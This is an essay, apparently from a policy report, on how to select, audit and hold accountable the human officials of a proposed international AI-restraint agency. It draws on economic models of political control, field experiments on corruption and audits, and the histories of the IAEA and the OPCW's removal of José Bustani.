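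If he proceeded in small steps instead, voters and other governments might recognise the pattern too late to act. Punishment is therefore a poor defence against this kind of abuse. It is safer to require the prior agreement of someone the leader can't dismiss, defund or frighten.

The same applies to governments on the council. Other members may be able to punish the United States or China, but they can't abolish either government, and neither country would be easy to replace in a regime designed around both. For a great power, *q* may be close to zero from the start.

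### Overseers who can't see or can't agree

Voters in Barro's model know exactly what the politician has done. Ferejohn makes the problem harder by letting them see only the results, which depend on both effort and luck. They can set a standard for those results and vote out anyone who falls short. If the standard is too low, the politician can meet it with little effort, but if it is too high, she expects to lose her job whatever she does and takes what she can before leaving.

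In Ferejohn's simplest example, luck is equally likely to be anywhere between the worst and the best. Even under the standard that he calculates to be best for voters, the politician makes an effort only in the luckier half of cases. In the other half she does nothing and accepts dismissal, because meeting the standard would take more effort than the job is worth to her.

Germán Gieczewski and Christopher Li (2023), in a comment on *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, correct a mistake in Ferejohn's calculation. They show that voters can do better than he thought by making their standard more lenient over time, which gets more effort out of the politician early on. Growing leniency would suit a restraint agency poorly, because its officials might have more power and better connections after ten years than after one. The model is about laziness and doesn't cover officials who become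 more dangerous over time.

A restraint agency would be especially hard to judge by results, since a year without a disaster may have nothing to do with its inspections. The council would have to examine what officials did as well as the results. For example, it could hide a harmless but undeclared cluster of chips and see whether inspectors found it.

Disagreement among the overseers can be worse than ignorance. If a Director-General needs eleven votes from a council of twenty states to keep her job, and each state votes for her if she gives it enough chips, she only has to satisfy the eleven that ask for least. The other nine would rather have a few chips than none, so they lower their demands, and the eleven have to lower theirs to stay in the group. Ferejohn shows that this kind of competition continues until everyone asks for nothing and the official is free of control.

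His solution is for voters to judge the official by how well she serves everyone. The twenty states could agree to renew her contract only if inspectors found most of the hidden test clusters, wherever they were. She would still have an incentive to offer individual states special favours to break the agreement. And if the states wanted different things from the regime, they might never agree on a common test.

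The threat of replacement also depends on who the replacement would be. Ferejohn finds that voters have less control when a party that loses office can expect to regain it soon, because losing matters less. If Washington and Beijing took turns nominating the Director-General, each would know that if its nominee were dismissed, it would lose the post for only a few years. They could also agree not to look too closely at each other's nominees. Ferejohn sets aside such collusion, which he considers implausible among many competitors, but a restraint regime might have only two.

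### Long chains and independent checks

Even if nobody acts selfishly, each extra step between the public and the inspectors adds a chance of failure. Suppose citizens want their government to prevent dangerous training runs. The government has to give its council member the right instructions, the council member has to pass them on to the agency, and the agency has to carry them out. If each has a 90 per cent chance of doing its part faithfully, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. With five steps it would be about 59 per cent. For a chain of three to be 90 per cent reliable, each step would have to be about 96.5 per cent reliable.

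Adding people can also make a system safer, if each of them can stop a mistake. The MIRI draft requires inspectors representing both the United States and China to approve every medium-sized training run. If each side would wrongly approve 10 per cent of dangerous runs, and their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 1 per cent. The rule would also block more harmless runs. If each side would wrongly reject 10 per cent of those, again independently, at least one side would reject 19 per cent.

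So the number of overseers matters less than whether they can block each other's decisions or merely pass them on. Their independence matters too. Two inspectors who learned from the same manual will tend to miss the same tricks, so the second adds less protection than one trained differently would. If one political faction controls the government, the council seat and the agency's staff, they may well work together smoothly for years, but nobody in the chain will object when the faction wants something improper.

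### When the inspector and the inspected make a deal

Independent inspectors can stop being independent if someone pays them. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) looks at organisations in which people on different levels can form coalitions. Tirole argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information that passes through the organisation.

Collusion is hard to prevent because both sides can gain from it. Suppose a company would gain 10 by hiding an illegal training run, and the inspector who discovers it would get a bonus of 1 for reporting it. Any bribe between 1 and 10 leaves both better off. The agency could outbid the company by offering a bonus of more than 10. It could also reduce the value of bribes by making them harder to hide. If the inspector had to spend half of any bribe on concealing it, even a bribe of 10 would be worth only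 5 to him, and a bonus slightly above 5 would be enough.

Large bonuses create a new problem, though, because they give inspectors a reason to exaggerate violations, or to demand money for not inventing them. Someone would then have to check the inspectors' evidence. For the most valuable AI projects, the necessary bonus might also be more than any public agency could afford. (*A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies*, a short paper from 2010, argues that Tirole's article contains an error, but this example doesn't depend on his mathematics.)

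Inspectors can collude without writing a false report. Mehmet Bac and Serkan Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish between a supervisor who hides what he has found and one who takes money not to look. An inspector who finds a forbidden program and deletes the record may leave traces in the access logs. If he has agreed never to open the server room, he has nothing to delete, and his report that he found no violation is true. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the people in charge can ignore this second kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. This is a reason to invest in automatic monitoring and to record which rooms the inspectors never entered.

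An inspector can be corrupted without a cash bribe. A company could offer him a job in five years' time, and a government could appeal to his patriotism. Neither leaves a bank transfer for auditors to find, and a bonus won't necessarily change the mind of an inspector who thinks he is protecting his country.

### Choosing good people and punishing bad ones

Most of these methods take people's motives as given and try to change their behaviour with rewards and punishments. Ferejohn explicitly assumes that all candidates have the same preferences and abilities, so his voters gain nothing by choosing carefully between them. The alternative is to pick officials who would behave well without such incentives. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes selecting good types from sanctioning poor performance. James Madison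 argued in the *Federalist Papers* that a constitution should do both, first finding wise and virtuous rulers and then taking precautions to keep them virtuous.

Accountability, as Fearon defines it, depends on someone's power to reward or punish an official. A good official would behave well without such incentives, so selecting good officials is attractive where overseers can't watch closely or where officials have to respond to events that the rules didn't anticipate. Both conditions are likely in AI, where the Director-General might have to decide within days whether a new training method is dangerous.

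In the model of dismissal, a conscience works like an extra cost. If abusing her position would cost an official *c* in guilt or self-respect, she stays honest when

*g* ≤ *c* + *q* × *dw*/(1 − *d*)

When she can't be caught or removed, *q* is zero and only *c* is left, so choosing the right people matters most in the posts that are hardest to supervise. But relying on that choice is risky, because nobody can observe *c* directly and ambitious people have every reason to pretend theirs is high.

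A clean record is better evidence of honesty when it comes from a job where abuse paid but was often caught. Suppose half of all candidates are honest by conviction, and the other half would abuse their position whenever it paid. Under strict supervision, everyone behaves, so after three years the council still can't tell the two groups apart. In a looser job where abuse did pay, and where supervisors caught and removed half of the remaining offenders each year, only one in eight of the selfish candidates would survive for three years. About 89 per cent of the people with clean records would then be honest, but the selfish candidates would have abused their positions until they were caught. A council choosing a Director-General might reasonably give extra weight to candidates who once had a good opportunity to be corrupt and didn't take it.

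Selecting overseers also creates a regress, because somebody has to choose the selectors. A corrupt council would look for a compliant Director-General. This is less likely to succeed if the selectors have conflicting interests. The American and Chinese governments, for example, would be unlikely to agree on a candidate secretly loyal to either, although they might agree on someone weak.

Even good officials can behave worse when they fear losing their jobs. *The Politician and the Judge*, by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, compares elected politicians with judges who cannot be voted out. Elections let the public screen out bad officials and discipline the rest, but they also tempt officials to neglect minorities and to pander, doing what is popular when they know something else would be better. A Director-General seeking renewal might keep a harmful ban because lifting it would frighten the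 public, or lift a necessary one because businesses complained.

A Director-General with a judge's job security could ignore such pressure, but she could also ignore justified complaints, and she would still have ambitions. Maskin and Tirole suppose that officials want to leave a legacy, and point out that the "great things" an official is proud of might be favours for an interest group that rewards her later. In an AI agency, the legacy might be a reputation for having saved the world, which would give her a reason to exaggerate the danger even if no one paid her to. The council could still give her a long, secure term, but reduce this risk by leaving the final decision on extending a ban to people who would get no credit for it.

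## Can officials be chosen and watched so that they behave well?

A council can pick a trustworthy Director-General only if its members have some idea of what a trustworthy person would do, but it would never appoint anyone if they first had to settle their disagreements about values. The American and Chinese governments disagree about elections, religion and free speech. People within a single country disagree about how much the living should give up to protect future generations, which affects how long a ban on AI training should last.

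### A minimum standard

A standard of conduct for officials could start with a few things nearly everyone wants. An overseer shouldn't use the job to enrich herself, her friends or her home country's companies. She should respect the rights of the people she inspects and give up her power when her term ends or the council dismisses her. People who agree on little else can accept these rules, because each side fears what the other side's officials would do without them.

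Outsiders can also check most of this. It is fairly easy to find out whether an official owns shares in an AI company or has refused to leave office, and much harder to find out whether she is wise. Respect for rights is difficult to check because governments disagree about which rights people have. A list of specific prohibitions would probably work better than a promise to respect human rights. For example, the rules could forbid inspectors from reading private messages or passing researchers' names to a security service.

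The minimum standard leaves some important decisions to officials' judgment. Suppose a laboratory wants an exemption to train a very large model for cancer research, and the agency's engineers estimate a one in 10,000 chance that the model would escape control. One honest official might approve the project and another might refuse it, without either breaking a rule, because they weigh today's patients against a small chance of catastrophe differently. The council could write instructions for such cases, or accept that choosing an official also means choosing her moral views.

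### Can institutions learn what people value?

A more ambitious approach would try to align the regime with everything people care about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. It argues that information about what people want gets lost as it moves up through an organisation. A user of a social network wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users, advertisers count views and investors count quarterly revenue. In a restraint regime, citizens might want safety from dangerous AI without losing medical progress, while the council looked only at the number of sites inspected.

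Edelman and colleagues think the usual ways of recording values make this worse. Economists often use preferences, which rank options but contain no reasons, so an addict's choice looks the same as a considered one. AI companies often write values as plain text, such as "be helpful", which readers can interpret in many ways and lobbyists can fill with slogans. Edelman and colleagues instead want "thick models of value", which would record the reasons behind a value and how it relates to others, and would separate lasting values from passing wants.

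In one existing example, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who first answers "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may, after reflection, say that they want the girl to be able to consult mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. The method combines these judgments into a graph to find the values that participants consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

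A council could use something similar to write the Director-General's instructions on exemptions. But the participants all came from one country and were discussing a chatbot's answers, so they had little to gain by misrepresenting their values, unlike governments arguing over who may build chip factories. Whoever designed the interviews would also decide what counts as a value and what counts as a slogan, and could use that power to censor views. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

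An official could know the public's values perfectly and still not act on them. When choosing officials, the council would probably have to rely on the minimum standard and hope to find candidates who would keep to it when nobody was watching.

### Who applies for public jobs?

The council can choose only from people who want the job. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested whether dishonest people in India were more likely to want government work. They recruited 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore, asked each to roll a die 42 times and report the results, and paid more for higher numbers. Honest rolls average 3.5, so a student who reported mostly fives and sixes had almost certainly cheated, even though nobody could prove that any particular roll was misreported.

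About 34 per cent of the students reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1 per cent of the time. Those who cheated were 6.3 per cent more likely to want a government job.

To see whether the game measured anything important, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses, whose attendance Hanna and a colleague had tracked with random checks over two years for an earlier experiment. Nurses with above-median scores were 7.1 per cent more likely to be fraudulently absent. This modest difference might help an agency compare groups of applicants but wouldn't justify rejecting anyone. The nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery and success at work predicted neither their absences nor their dice scores, perhaps because people know what they are supposed to say.

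*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which regularly ranks as one of the least corrupt countries in the world. The study tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on a screen and then reported which number they had thought of. They won money if the number they reported matched the roll.

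An honest player wins a sixth of the time. If a player cheats in some share of the rounds, she wins all of those and a sixth of the rest. Barfort and colleagues could therefore work backwards from the number of wins, *Y*, to an estimate of how often she cheated:

cheat rate = 6/5 × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

Someone with 20 wins, for example, has an estimated cheat rate of 40 per cent. Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Cheat rates varied much more between individuals than between these two groups. About one student in six hardly cheated, and about one in five cheated almost every time.

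Money seems to explain part of the Danish result. The more honest students gave more to charity and cared less about their salaries, and public jobs in Denmark pay less than private ones. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at hypothetical salaries, more of the dishonest ones chose public jobs when public pay was higher.

In the model of dismissal, higher pay keeps officials honest because they have more to lose, but the Danish results suggest it would also attract people who care more about money and cheat more. An AI agency might have to match company salaries for some engineers, whose work colleagues can check, but it could pay less for posts with a lot of discretion, where honesty matters most and the prestige of the job might attract enough candidates anyway.

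The difference between India and Denmark may come from what students expect to earn in government. Where officials often take bribes, a dishonest student can expect to earn more than the official salary. In Denmark, the same student would probably earn more in finance. Two countries are too few to establish this, and the other studies that Barfort and colleagues cite have mixed results. One found a similar pattern at two Indian universities, while another found no link between bribery in a game and career plans among Indonesian students. All of these studies measured what students wanted to do, not whom governments hired.

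If the explanation is right, though, an agency's early reputation would affect who applied later. A few unpunished scandals could bring in more dishonest applicants, who would then cause more scandals. Officials need watching even in Denmark, where courts since 2015 have convicted more than ten fairly senior public employees of taking bribes from Atea, an IT company that wanted government contracts. The bribes, worth between $1,000 and $50,000, were mostly gifts such as trips and discounts on computer equipment. AI companies could easily offer inspectors similar gifts.

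Competence may be easier to select for than honesty. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) used data on every municipal politician and national legislator in Sweden, and on the rest of the population. For men, the data included military assessments of intelligence and leadership. In an earlier draft, they reported that municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the general population. Privileged upbringings don't seem to explain this, because the pattern remained when they took family background into account. Politicians also came from all social classes in remarkably even proportions.

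So a democracy can choose able leaders without drawing them all from an elite. This is encouraging for a restraint regime, since many of its likely failures would come from incompetence. But Swedish parties and voters choose among people they can watch for years in local politics, and a few diplomats choosing an agency head in private might do worse. Also, if a Director-General turned out to be dishonest, being very able would make her more dangerous.

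### What power does to people

Someone who was honest when the council appointed her may not stay that way. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested this with business students in Switzerland. They had some students act as leaders and divide real money between themselves and followers who had no say. Leaders could choose a fair split or a selfish one, which cost followers six units for every five the leader gained.

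In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made one decision. With one follower and three options, a leader had about a 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly. Having three followers raised this to 61 per cent, and adding a fourth option raised it to 78 per cent. The fourth option was selfish and very lucrative, so part of the increase probably came from greater temptation, which powerful jobs also bring.

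The second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish choice. The researchers then gave some leaders more followers and, later, the lucrative fourth option. Of the leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power stuck to that in every later round, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power.

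Leaders who scored as more honest on a personality questionnaire started out less selfish, but power corrupted them too. Power had the strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone, although a finding from 168 students is a poor basis for hiring decisions.

The students played anonymously for less than $100 each and faced no punishment, so we can't infer from the experiments how often a Director-General would abuse her position. They do suggest that a clean record as a junior inspector is weak evidence about how someone would run the agency, and that officials need more supervision after promotion than before it. But organisations often supervise their junior staff most closely.

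### Keeping out the most dangerous people

A cruel or power-hungry leader could do far more damage than a few inspectors who accept free trips. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue for keeping malevolent people out of powerful positions. They mean people with very high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends). These four traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad, tend to occur together and are fairly stable over a person's life.

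Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who were cruel in their personal conduct as well as their policies. Stalin, for instance, gave detailed instructions for torture. People like this may be overrepresented among leaders, because they crave power and ruthlessness helps them get it. With advanced AI, a malevolent dictator might rule permanently. Althaus and Baumann also expect such leaders to take bigger risks, ignore warnings and make more threats, all of which would be dangerous in someone who could decide which AI projects to stop.

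They admit that the evidence for some of these links is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who caused disasters, and political instability or extreme ideologies may matter more than personality. But they point to leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who rose within autocratic systems and used their power relatively well. If personality made no difference, it would be harder to explain why rulers in such similar positions behaved so differently.

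Identifying malevolent people is difficult. Psychologists mostly study those who have ended up in prison or treatment, and they rely on interviews and questionnaires that a clever person can fake. The most dangerous people control their impulses, charm their colleagues and stay out of trouble, so they are never diagnosed. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to manipulate. They suggest asking former colleagues, checking backgrounds thoroughly and perhaps, one day, using brain scans. About four years later, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported little sign of progress.

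Even a good test would make many mistakes, because malevolent people are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 candidates were dangerous, and a test flagged 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 18 dangerous candidates and 49 others.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous candidates | 18 | 2 |
| Other candidates | 49 | 931 |

Nearly three-quarters of the people the test flags are harmless, so it would be outrageous to dismiss or publicly shame someone on this evidence. But the test is quite useful for narrowing down a list of applicants, because only about 0.2 per cent of those it clears are dangerous, compared with 2 per cent of all applicants. The agency would lose 49 acceptable candidates but would still have hundreds left.

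This assumes that dangerous people can't fake the test. If they could, and the test flagged only 20 per cent of them, about 1.7 per cent of the cleared candidates would be dangerous. The test would then achieve almost nothing, and might do harm if the council trusted the results and supervised people less.

Althaus and Baumann recognise that governments could also abuse screening by branding their opponents psychopaths. In a restraint regime, the Chinese or US government could block an independent-minded candidate by leaking a bad test result. A Director-General investigating a member state could suddenly face a psychiatric examination.

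This would be harder if examiners acceptable to both governments tested every candidate in the same way before nomination, if each candidate could see and answer the evidence, and if the council could remove a sitting official only for what she had done. Past conduct should count for more than a personality score, since others can check it and the candidate can dispute it.

None of this would apply to the most powerful overseers, the American and Chinese leaders. The regime wouldn't choose them, and neither would agree to a psychological test as a condition of membership. For national leaders, Althaus and Baumann rely on political stability, democracy, and checks and balances. They mention that people chosen by lot would be no more malevolent than the general population, which might be better than choosing leaders through contests that the most ruthless tend to win.

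### What audits can do

Screening will miss some officials who would misbehave, so the regime would also have to monitor officials once they are in office. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment on monitoring in over 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken had the authorities tell some randomly chosen villages that they were certain to be audited. Engineers then estimated the quantity and price of everything that had gone into each road, and Olken compared their totals with what the village claimed to have spent.

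The threat of a guaranteed audit reduced the missing money by about eight percentage points, more than enough to make the audits worth their cost. In some villages, both with and without a guaranteed audit, Olken also encouraged residents to take part in monitoring. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. A labourer notices when he hasn't been paid, but no individual loses much when the road contains too little gravel, so everyone can leave the complaining to others.

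A restraint agency would probably get the same uneven help from outsiders. Companies would complain about an inspector who delayed their applications, but only rivals who found out would have a similar reason to report one who didn't search a company's site fully.

Strong audits may also discourage people from helping. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's experiment and found that encouraging residents to take part had a large effect in villages without audits but none in villages with them. Perhaps residents saw no point in doing the auditors' work. Similarly, an agency that advertised its inspections as complete could lose tips from engineers who assumed it already knew. It would therefore need to keep rewarding whistleblowers even when its own checks seemed to be working.

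Brazil provides evidence on a larger scale, because its federal government chose municipalities for audits at random. Avis and colleagues (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimated from a sample of the reports that local officials had diverted 30 per cent of the audited funds. They calculated that the audits saved about 567,000 reais a year per municipality, including effects on nearby places. An average municipality received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, so at that rate officials would have diverted about 4.5 million. The audits therefore prevented roughly an eighth of the corruption.

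Audits could reduce corruption by helping voters remove corrupt mayors, by making mayors afraid of losing elections, or by making them afraid of the law. Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to fear of legal and other penalties outside elections. This is encouraging for an agency with unelected officials, but only if somebody can prosecute them. International officials often have legal immunity for their official acts, so the regime would need a rule on who can lift it.

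Elections still seem to have helped. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) compares Brazilian mayors who could run again with those barred by the limit of two consecutive terms. Mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27 per cent less, as the model of dismissal would predict. Auditors visited towns chosen at random, but which mayors were in their last term was not random, so differences in experience could explain some of the gap. The effect was larger where residents had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption, perhaps because the hope of another term matters most when little else restrains a mayor.

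### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor is of little use if he depends on the organisation he is auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Because the factories chose and paid the auditors, the auditors had a reason to please them, and routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

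The researchers changed the arrangement for a random group of factories, assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and sending other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But a regulator would have good reasons to adopt all of them, because random assignment alone wouldn't stop a factory from bribing the auditor it was assigned.

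The White House accord of September 2026 requires each AI company to have an outside auditor. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will be in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors were before the experiment. A restraint agency could pay inspectors centrally and assign them by lottery shortly before each visit, so that a company wouldn't know whom to approach. The lottery would offer less protection if only a few people in the world were qualified, because a company could make friends with all of them.

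### Does it help to tell the public?

Auditors can also publish what they find and let voters respond. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) compared Brazilian towns whose audit reports came out before the municipal elections with towns that auditors reached only afterwards. Publication reduced sitting mayors' chances of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more in towns with a local radio station.

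Later trials were less encouraging. In the Metaketa I project, several teams of political scientists ran coordinated experiments in Africa and Latin America that gave voters information about their politicians' performance before elections. In *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (2019), Thad Dunning and colleagues combined the results and found no evidence that, on average, the information changed how people voted.

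These results don't necessarily conflict. The Brazilian reports came from an official auditor, and local radio could spread the news to a whole town, so opponents could campaign on it. A message from researchers may get less attention, and voters may doubt it or already know it. Either way, a report on a website would do little to control a restraint agency unless journalists, opposition parties or governments had a reason to use it. Even then, the public couldn't vote out a Director-General and could only press governments to remove her, which would work only in countries where governments have to listen.

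### A small, secret agency

The methods that worked in these studies would suit ordinary inspectors best. Inspectors would make hundreds of similar visits, so the agency could repeat a random sample of them and compare the results. It could also identify any inspector who rarely found violations at sites where colleagues often did.

Statistics are much less useful for judging top officials. Barfort and colleagues needed 40 rounds of a very simple game to estimate roughly how often one student cheated. A Director-General might decide on five large exemptions a year, each for a different reason, and it might take years to learn whether any of them was a mistake, so nobody could calculate how often she cheated. But with so few decisions, outsiders could examine every one in full, much as the auditors in Olken's experiment visited every project in the villages where an audit was certain.

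Secrecy would make those outsiders' work harder. An engineer can measure a village road without learning anything dangerous, but someone who checks an exemption may need to read the code of a powerful AI model. Few people would have both the skills and the permission, and many of them would know each other or hope to work for the same companies. The agency could immediately publish how many exemptions it had granted, to whom and for what purpose, and keep only the technical files secret. People who didn't owe their jobs to the Director-General would still need to read those files. For example, the American and Chinese governments could each appoint their own auditors.

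The stakes would also be far higher. In pilot tests, Barfort and colleagues found that students didn't cheat more when they could win more, but the sums were only a few dollars. An AI company might gain billions from an illegal training run, and a government might gain a military advantage. No experiment has tested how many honest people would stay honest when offered that much, or when they believed their country's survival depended on ignoring a violation.

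High stakes also change what counts as success. If audits cut the money missing from road projects by a third, villages get much better roads, but an agency that prevented only a third of forbidden training runs would have failed, because a single dangerous model could be enough for a catastrophe. The agency would need several independent ways of catching each violation, including some that don't rely on its own staff.

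Finally, the auditors in Indonesia and Brazil had the backing of a national government, which no village official or mayor could dismiss. An auditor who investigated the United States or China for the agency would depend on those same governments for money, staff and permission to enter buildings.

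## How have powerful international bodies behaved so far?

International officials have long had to check on governments that pay them and can refuse them access. Weapons inspectors work only where states admit them, and Interpol depends on information from governments that might misuse it. None of these bodies could halt an industry, as an AI restraint agency might, but their history is probably the best available evidence of how such an agency's officials would behave and who would correct them.

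Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, offer a way to compare these bodies. They use the word accountability only for judgment after the fact. A rule that two inspectors must approve a training run is a check, because it can stop a bad decision. Dismissing an inspector who approved a dangerous run is accountability, although the fear of dismissal may also deter him beforehand. They identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics:

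| Mechanism | Who imposes the consequence | What the power-holder can lose | Possible example in an AI restraint regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career or pay | The Director-General dismisses a corrupt inspector |
| Supervisory | Member states | Freedom to act, or office | The council recalls the Director-General |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | A government withholds its contribution |
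| Legal | Courts | Authority, money or liberty | Judges cancel an unlawful order |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital or customers | Investors leave a company that hides chips |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation | National AI institutes stop sharing test results with the agency |
| Public reputational | Other organisations and the public | Prestige | Newspapers reveal exemptions for favoured companies |

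Critics often call bodies like the World Bank unaccountable, while the Bank's officials reply that they answer to member states all the time. Grant and Keohane think the officials mean accountability to those who gave them their power, while the critics mean accountability to the people their decisions affect. International organisations do well by the officials' standard, and Grant and Keohane consider them more accountable in many respects than powerful states are. But these organisations answer mainly to powerful states. Outsiders have no world ombudsman to complain to and no reliable way to sue for compensation.

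### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. Governments declare what nuclear material they have, and inspectors verify the declarations with measurements, cameras, seals and samples. The agency can't force its way into a building or punish anyone. Its board of member states can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

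This limited power has achieved a good deal. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. According to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, there was general agreement by 1998 that Iraq's programmes to build weapons of mass destruction had ended. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and the following March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right, but they had no power to make a government act on their findings, and the United States invaded within two weeks.

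Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, even though they regularly visited the country's declared sites. This serious failure led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access. It has made hiding a programme harder, but it is voluntary, so the governments with the most to hide can refuse it.

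Mohamed ElBaradei's career at the International Atomic Energy Agency shows that a great power can fail to remove the head of an international body. The US government opposed his reappointment in 2005 after disagreements over Iraq and Iran, and the Washington Post reported that American officials had listened to his phone calls, looking for reasons to remove him. Other board members didn't support the campaign, and the US dropped its opposition. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

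Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the IAEA's system strong on accountability but strained on correction, because the Security Council's permanent members can veto action against their friends and any country can leave the treaty. Rost acknowledges that these ratings are one analyst's judgments. The accountability rating is also based mainly on how well inspectors can observe states and report them to the board, so it is weaker evidence of how well anyone controls the inspectors.

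Events in Iran have put the system under much greater strain. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States later joined the attack and bombed nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since then. Before the attacks, the agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Nobody outside Iran can now verify where that uranium is. By November 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, and the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

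The agency has used the tools it has. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and in October its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). An Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that inspectors could visit the damaged sites only after the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. At a board meeting that November, the United States, which had bombed those sites, joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

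An AI agency would face the same difficulty if its strongest members reserved the right to use force. The MIRI draft requires governments to gather their chips at declared sites, and a government that had watched the strikes on Iran might reasonably fear that its declarations would be used to choose targets. It would have a reason to hide some chips even if it had no plans to train a forbidden model.

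### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. In May 2000 its members unanimously gave its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second four-year term. Less than two years later, the American official John Bolton told him to resign or face the consequences.

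Bustani refused, and the US government asked the agency's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in him. The motion won 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions. It failed because it needed two-thirds of all council members, so abstentions counted against it. The United States then called a special session of all member states, where only votes for and against counted. On April 22, 2002, 48 states voted to dismiss him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The motion passed because the 48 were well over two-thirds of the votes counted, although they were fewer than half of the delegations taking part.

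Money probably influenced the vote. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger (2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*) that it had hinted it would withhold the rest of its contribution if Bustani stayed. Diplomats later said Washington had warned that other countries, including Japan, might do the same. The United States and Japan together paid almost half the budget, so Bustani thought the agency could collapse. In Grant and Keohane's terms, a funder used fiscal accountability to control the outcome of supervisory accountability.

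The American government said Bustani was a bad manager. It blamed him for a financial crisis that had limited the agency to 55 per cent of its planned inspections, and accused him of threatening five countries with punitive inspections after they complained. It also objected to his attempt to remove his Australian deputy. Bustani replied that the Americans had imposed a budget too small for the work.

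Bustani instead attributes his dismissal to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there. He believed they would find no chemical weapons, which would undermine the American case for war. Several officials involved in the events support his account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. Bolton dismissed it as an argument Bustani made only after the invasion, but Bustani had suggested much the same thing to Mother Jones (2002) about nine months before the invasion began. At the time, the US representative to the OPCW called that account a misrepresentation and said Washington would welcome Iraq into the treaty.

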